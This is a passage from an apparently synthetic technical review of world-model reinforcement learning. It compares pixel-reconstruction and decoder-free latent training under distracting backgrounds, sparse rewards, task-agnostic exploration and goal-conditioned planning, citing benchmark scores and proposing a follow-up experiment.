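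Which method does best also depends on how the background moves. Zhang and colleagues, who built StarWM, tested six control tasks, with three runs each, on video backgrounds that either played in order or showed a random frame at each step. R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, led on most tasks when the video played in order. StarWM, which uses attention to limit what its pixel loss can put into the latent, led on five of the six tasks with random frames. On plain backgrounds, StarWM matched DreamerV3.

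StarWM's results depend on how its attention is trained. One of its training signals favours anything that stays the same within an episode and differs between episodes. The fixed target in the reaching task fits that description, and StarWM scored 690 on this task when the distractors were random frames. A video played in order also fits it, and with that distractor the score fell to 391. Using the reward to guide the attention as well raised it to 789. In the ball-in-cup task the ball moves on its own, so neither of StarWM's signals tracks it reliably, and StarWM scored 98 with random frames and 114 with ordered video. Reward guidance raised both scores to about 300, still far below the 905 that MuDreamer scored in a different setup.

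In StarWM, the pixel loss does not train the attention. When Zhang and colleagues let the gradients from reconstruction and latent prediction reach it, performance collapsed with random frames. The same change did no harm in NoisyShape, their test environment with a geometric shape, where the object that was easiest to reconstruct was also the one the agent controlled. This suggests that a pixel loss is a good guide when the parts of the image that reduce the loss most are also the parts that matter.

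Some benchmarks make distractors look less harmful than they are. The robot in these control tasks is always near the centre of the frame, so random crops remove background but almost never the robot. This is why cropping worked very well in the 2021 experiments. When the researchers zoomed the camera out on two tasks, the normalized score of an agent trained with crops fell from 0.34 to 0.23, the same score as an agent trained on flipped images, which keep all the background. The spreads were about 0.1 or more, so the drop is uncertain, but it fits the explanation.

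### Rewards that rarely arrive

An agent without a decoder usually relies on rewards and values to decide what its latent should keep. Before the first reward, they give it almost no guidance. Suppose the value estimate is a weighted sum of the latent's features, $V(z) = w \cdot z$. The critic's loss for a step from latent $z$ to latent $z'$ with reward $r$ is

$$L = \big(w \cdot z - r - \gamma\, \bar{w} \cdot z'\big)^2,$$

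where $\bar{w}$ is a slowly updated copy of $w$. If every reward so far has been 0, then $w = \bar{w} = 0$ makes the loss zero for any encoder at all. The encoder learns from the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 2\big(w \cdot z - \gamma\, \bar{w} \cdot z'\big)\, w,$$

which shrinks to nothing as $w$ does. A reward predictor has the same problem, because always predicting 0 is correct. Nothing in these losses makes the encoder represent the ball, the target or anything else the agent will need once rewards arrive.

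Latent prediction can make this worse, since a constant latent can be predicted perfectly. In the 2021 study, the simple agent's latents collapsed when the researchers removed reward prediction, even though the critic was still learning from rewards. Without distractors, the critic alone had been enough to prevent collapse. With video backgrounds, the critic's early value estimates were probably too noisy to guide the encoder.

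The cart-pole task in Burchi and Timofte's results comes close to a controlled test of the effect of reward. The agent must swing a pole upright by moving a cart. Two versions of the task have the same images and physics, but one gives more reward as the pole rises and the other gives reward only when the pole is nearly upright.

| Reward | DreamerV3, plain | MuDreamer, plain | DreamerV3, video | MuDreamer, video |
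|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 819 | 823 | 146 | 794 |
| Only when upright | 793 | 582 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With frequent rewards and a plain background, the pixel loss made no difference. With rare rewards, it raised the score by about 200 points, probably because DreamerV3 could learn to represent the pole before it had ever balanced it. With video backgrounds, that advantage disappeared and both agents scored zero. Each score comes from only three runs, so the 200-point gap is uncertain, but the zeros are not. MuDreamer can learn from predicting actions even without reward, but this was not enough in this task.

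Rare rewards do less harm if the agent sometimes gets them by accident. Random play scores 32 in the ball-in-cup task and 54 in a cart-pole task that starts with the pole upright and gives reward only while the pole stays up. With video backgrounds, MuDreamer scored 905 and 899 on these two tasks. In the sparse swing-up task, by contrast, random play scores 0.

*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* tested partial reconstruction on the ball-in-cup task with video backgrounds. Full reconstruction provides a signal when rewards are rare, but it also encodes the video. The decoder was therefore trained to draw only the task's objects on a black background, and this was enough for robust performance. Its target came from the simulator, which has exact information about which pixels are background. The paper describes finding the relevant pixels without this information as an open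 question, and notes that TIA had failed on the same task. The test covered only one task, and MuDreamer's score of 905 suggests that this task doesn't require a pixel loss.

Reward density also affects how agents compare on Atari. The same researchers found that two leading agents of the time, SPR and DrQ, did far better than a tuned version of an older agent across all 25 games, but most of the gap disappeared on the seven games with dense rewards.

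### Learning the latent before the task is known

In most of the experiments so far, the agent knew its task from the start. Reconstruction should be most useful when the task comes later, because an encoder that must serve every possible task has to keep all frames distinct. In a test close to this, Keller and colleagues had agents explore and learn a world model from what they saw before giving them a specific task.

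An agent without a task still needs a reward to learn from, so the team used 24 intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes itself. Curiosity rewards encourage it to seek situations where the model's predictions are poor or uncertain, entropy rewards encourage it to visit rarely seen states, and competency rewards encourage behaviour whose outcomes it can reliably tell apart. The team combined these rewards with three ways of training the latent: DreamerV3's pixel loss and the decoder-free losses of NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. All three agents share DreamerV3's memory and policy learning.

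Task rewards had no effect on the latent during exploration. A separate network learned to predict the rewards from the frozen latent, and the team used its predictions to train a task policy entirely in imagination. They call this zero-shot control because the agent has not yet collected any experience for the task.

Reconstruction was strongest in zero-shot control from images. In Craftax, a faster version of the survival game Crafter, the best combinations with curiosity and entropy rewards all used DreamerV3, which reconstructs pixels, and the top one reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Competency rewards did badly in Craftax overall, but better with the decoder-free models. In another test, agents explored a simulated walker's environment without a task, then had to make the walker stand, walk and run. DreamerV3 again worked particularly well from images with curiosity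 or entropy rewards, while R2-Dreamer did well when the input was the walker's joint readings.

The team then let the agents practise their new tasks for 200,000 steps in running or 500,000 in Craftax, keeping the world model and recorded data but resetting the policy. The decoder-free models were competitive after this practice. With joint readings as input, the two best results for running both used R2-Dreamer. In Craftax, however, agents using reconstruction still did best. The best of them scored 15.8 after practice, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million steps to match it.

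Practice probably helps the decoder-free models because task rewards now train the encoder, which can learn whatever exploration left out. Keller and colleagues point out that the study can't isolate the effect of the pixel loss. The three models also differ in their extra networks and loss weights, and they collected different data because each agent computed its intrinsic rewards from its own world model's memory. A latent that keeps more of the image might lead to better exploration, and the better data might then explain the higher scores. Training all three models on the same recordings would test this.

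None of these environments has a distracting background. A curious agent might even seek out a background video because it is hard to predict, and the pixel loss would then train the latent to encode it. The results therefore support reconstruction for unknown tasks in clean scenes, but it remains unclear whether it would help in cluttered ones.

The amount of training in imagination also changed the outcome. For the walker, more updates to the new policy inside the frozen world model improved both zero-shot control and later practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved zero-shot scores but made later practice less effective. Going to 500,000 didn't improve zero-shot scores further and harmed later practice much more. Keller and colleagues suspect that the model simulates familiar situations well and new ones badly, so the policy becomes committed to the familiar ones.

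### Planning and policy learning

LeWorldModel, the decoder-free model from the collapse experiments, learns from recordings without any rewards. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use it to plan towards a goal image. The encoder turns the goal image into a latent $z_g$. The planner searches by sampling, as PlaNet's does, but it scores each action sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted latent and the goal,

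$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the latent predicted at the end of the plan.

In the block-pushing task PushT, planning succeeded in 96.0% of trials (± 2.8). Adding a decoder and a reconstruction loss during training reduced this to 86.0% (± 7.5). The gap equals five of the 50 test trials. If each figure comes from three training runs, as in the paper's main PushT comparison, the gap is only about twice its standard error. Maes and colleagues suggest that the decoder makes the latent store visual details that control doesn't need. Other small changes had effects of similar size, such as raising the predictor's dropout (the share of the network randomly switched off during training) from 0.1 to 0.2, which cut success to 85.3%.

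The planner mattered more than the decoder. With the same kind of model, replacing the sampling planner with a gradient-based one gave success rates of 84%, 67% or 26%, depending on the gradient method. No score computed from the latent alone could predict all three rates.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, found the opposite effect when they trained a policy. Their method, LS-MBPO, improves the robot policy π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. It works as follows:

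1. A world model based on LeWorldModel learns from recorded robot trajectories. Its losses include a reconstruction loss on the predicted latents.
2. The frozen π0.5 policy proposes 50 actions from a real observation.
3. A small network corrects these actions five at a time, using the latent that the world model predicts at each point.
4. A success detector reads each predicted latent and gives a reward of 1 if the task looks complete.
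5. The small network learns from these rewards, with a penalty for straying far from the proposed actions.

On LIBERO Long, a set of multi-stage simulated household tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 52.0% of trials and LS-MBPO in 71.2%. The improvement was smaller without the reconstruction loss. Tang and colleagues show that result as a bar in a chart without giving the number, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

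They also compared three ways of training the world model's predictor, all with the reconstruction loss. The table gives the PSNR of images decoded from predicted latents, averaged over 100 steps of recorded actions.

| Training of the predictor | PSNR of predictions | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 18.5 dB | 61.4% |
| Several steps ahead, loss on the last prediction | 25.7 dB | 68.0% |
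| Several steps ahead, loss on every prediction | 27.9 dB | 71.2% |

Here pixel fidelity ranks the three models correctly, even though the policy never sees the images. When Tang and colleagues decoded the predictions and fed them back to π0.5 for new proposals, success was lower. The decoder therefore seems to help by shaping the latent. However, this comparison covers only three models, and chance could produce a gap about as large as the one between the last two over 500 trials.

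Tang and colleagues argue that their decoder result is compatible with LeWorldModel's because planning and policy learning need different information. They think planning benefits from a compact latent without unnecessary detail, while policy learning may require more detail about the objects because it involves choosing actions and estimating values in each state.

Earlier results contradict this as a general rule. Babaeizadeh and colleagues also used a planner, and their models that predicted images beat the one that predicted only rewards. MuDreamer and NE-Dreamer train policies in imagination without a pixel loss and match or beat DreamerV3 on many tasks.

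A narrower explanation fits better, which is that the extra detail from a decoder harms LeWorldModel because of how its planner compares latents, not because it plans. The planner uses a fixed distance that includes every feature of the latent, even irrelevant ones. Suppose one plan leaves the block 1 unit from its goal and matches every other feature, for a squared distance of 1. Another plan puts the block exactly right but differs by 1.2 in some irrelevant visual detail, for a squared distance of 1.44. The planner picks the first plan, even though the second is better. A policy network or a success detector can learn to ignore the irrelevant feature, and so can the reward predictor in Babaeizadeh's planner.

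Maes and colleagues found some evidence that planning depends on more than the information in the latent. In a simple navigation task, PLDM planned better than LeWorldModel, another decoder-free model, even though probes recovered the agent's position as accurately from LeWorldModel's latent as from PLDM's.

The two experiments also differ in their scenes and training data. PushT has one block and a flat, simple scene, while LIBERO Long has several camera views and many objects. LeWorldModel learned PushT from 20,000 expert episodes, and LS-MBPO had 200 noisy trajectories per task. A decoder may help more when there is less data or the scene is more complex. LS-MBPO also starts from a policy that succeeds half the time. When Tang and colleagues trained a policy in the same world model without π0.5's proposals or a penalty for straying from expert actions, success rates were very low.

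To separate the explanations, the same latents would have to serve both purposes. Researchers could train LeWorldModel with and without a decoder loss on both PushT and LIBERO Long, and use each frozen model in three ways:

- planning by distance to a goal latent, as Maes and colleagues do;
- planning with the success detector's score in place of the distance;
- training a network to correct an existing policy, as Tang and colleagues do.

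| If this explains the disagreement | The decoder loss should |
|---|---|
| Planning and policy learning need different information | hurt both planners and help the policy, on both tasks |
| The scenes and recordings differ | hurt on PushT and help on LIBERO Long, for all three uses |
| The fixed distance counts irrelevant features | hurt only the planner that uses it |

PushT would need its own starting policy, which could be trained by imitating the expert recordings. Without one, the policy might fail for the same reasons as the policies trained from scratch in frozen models of Pong. Five training runs per version, or 20 world models in total, would reduce the uncertainty in a PushT comparison like the one above to about 3.6 points, small enough to detect a 10-point effect. An LS-MBPO world model takes 12 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards and a LeWorldModel takes a few hours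 on one, so the whole experiment would take about a week.
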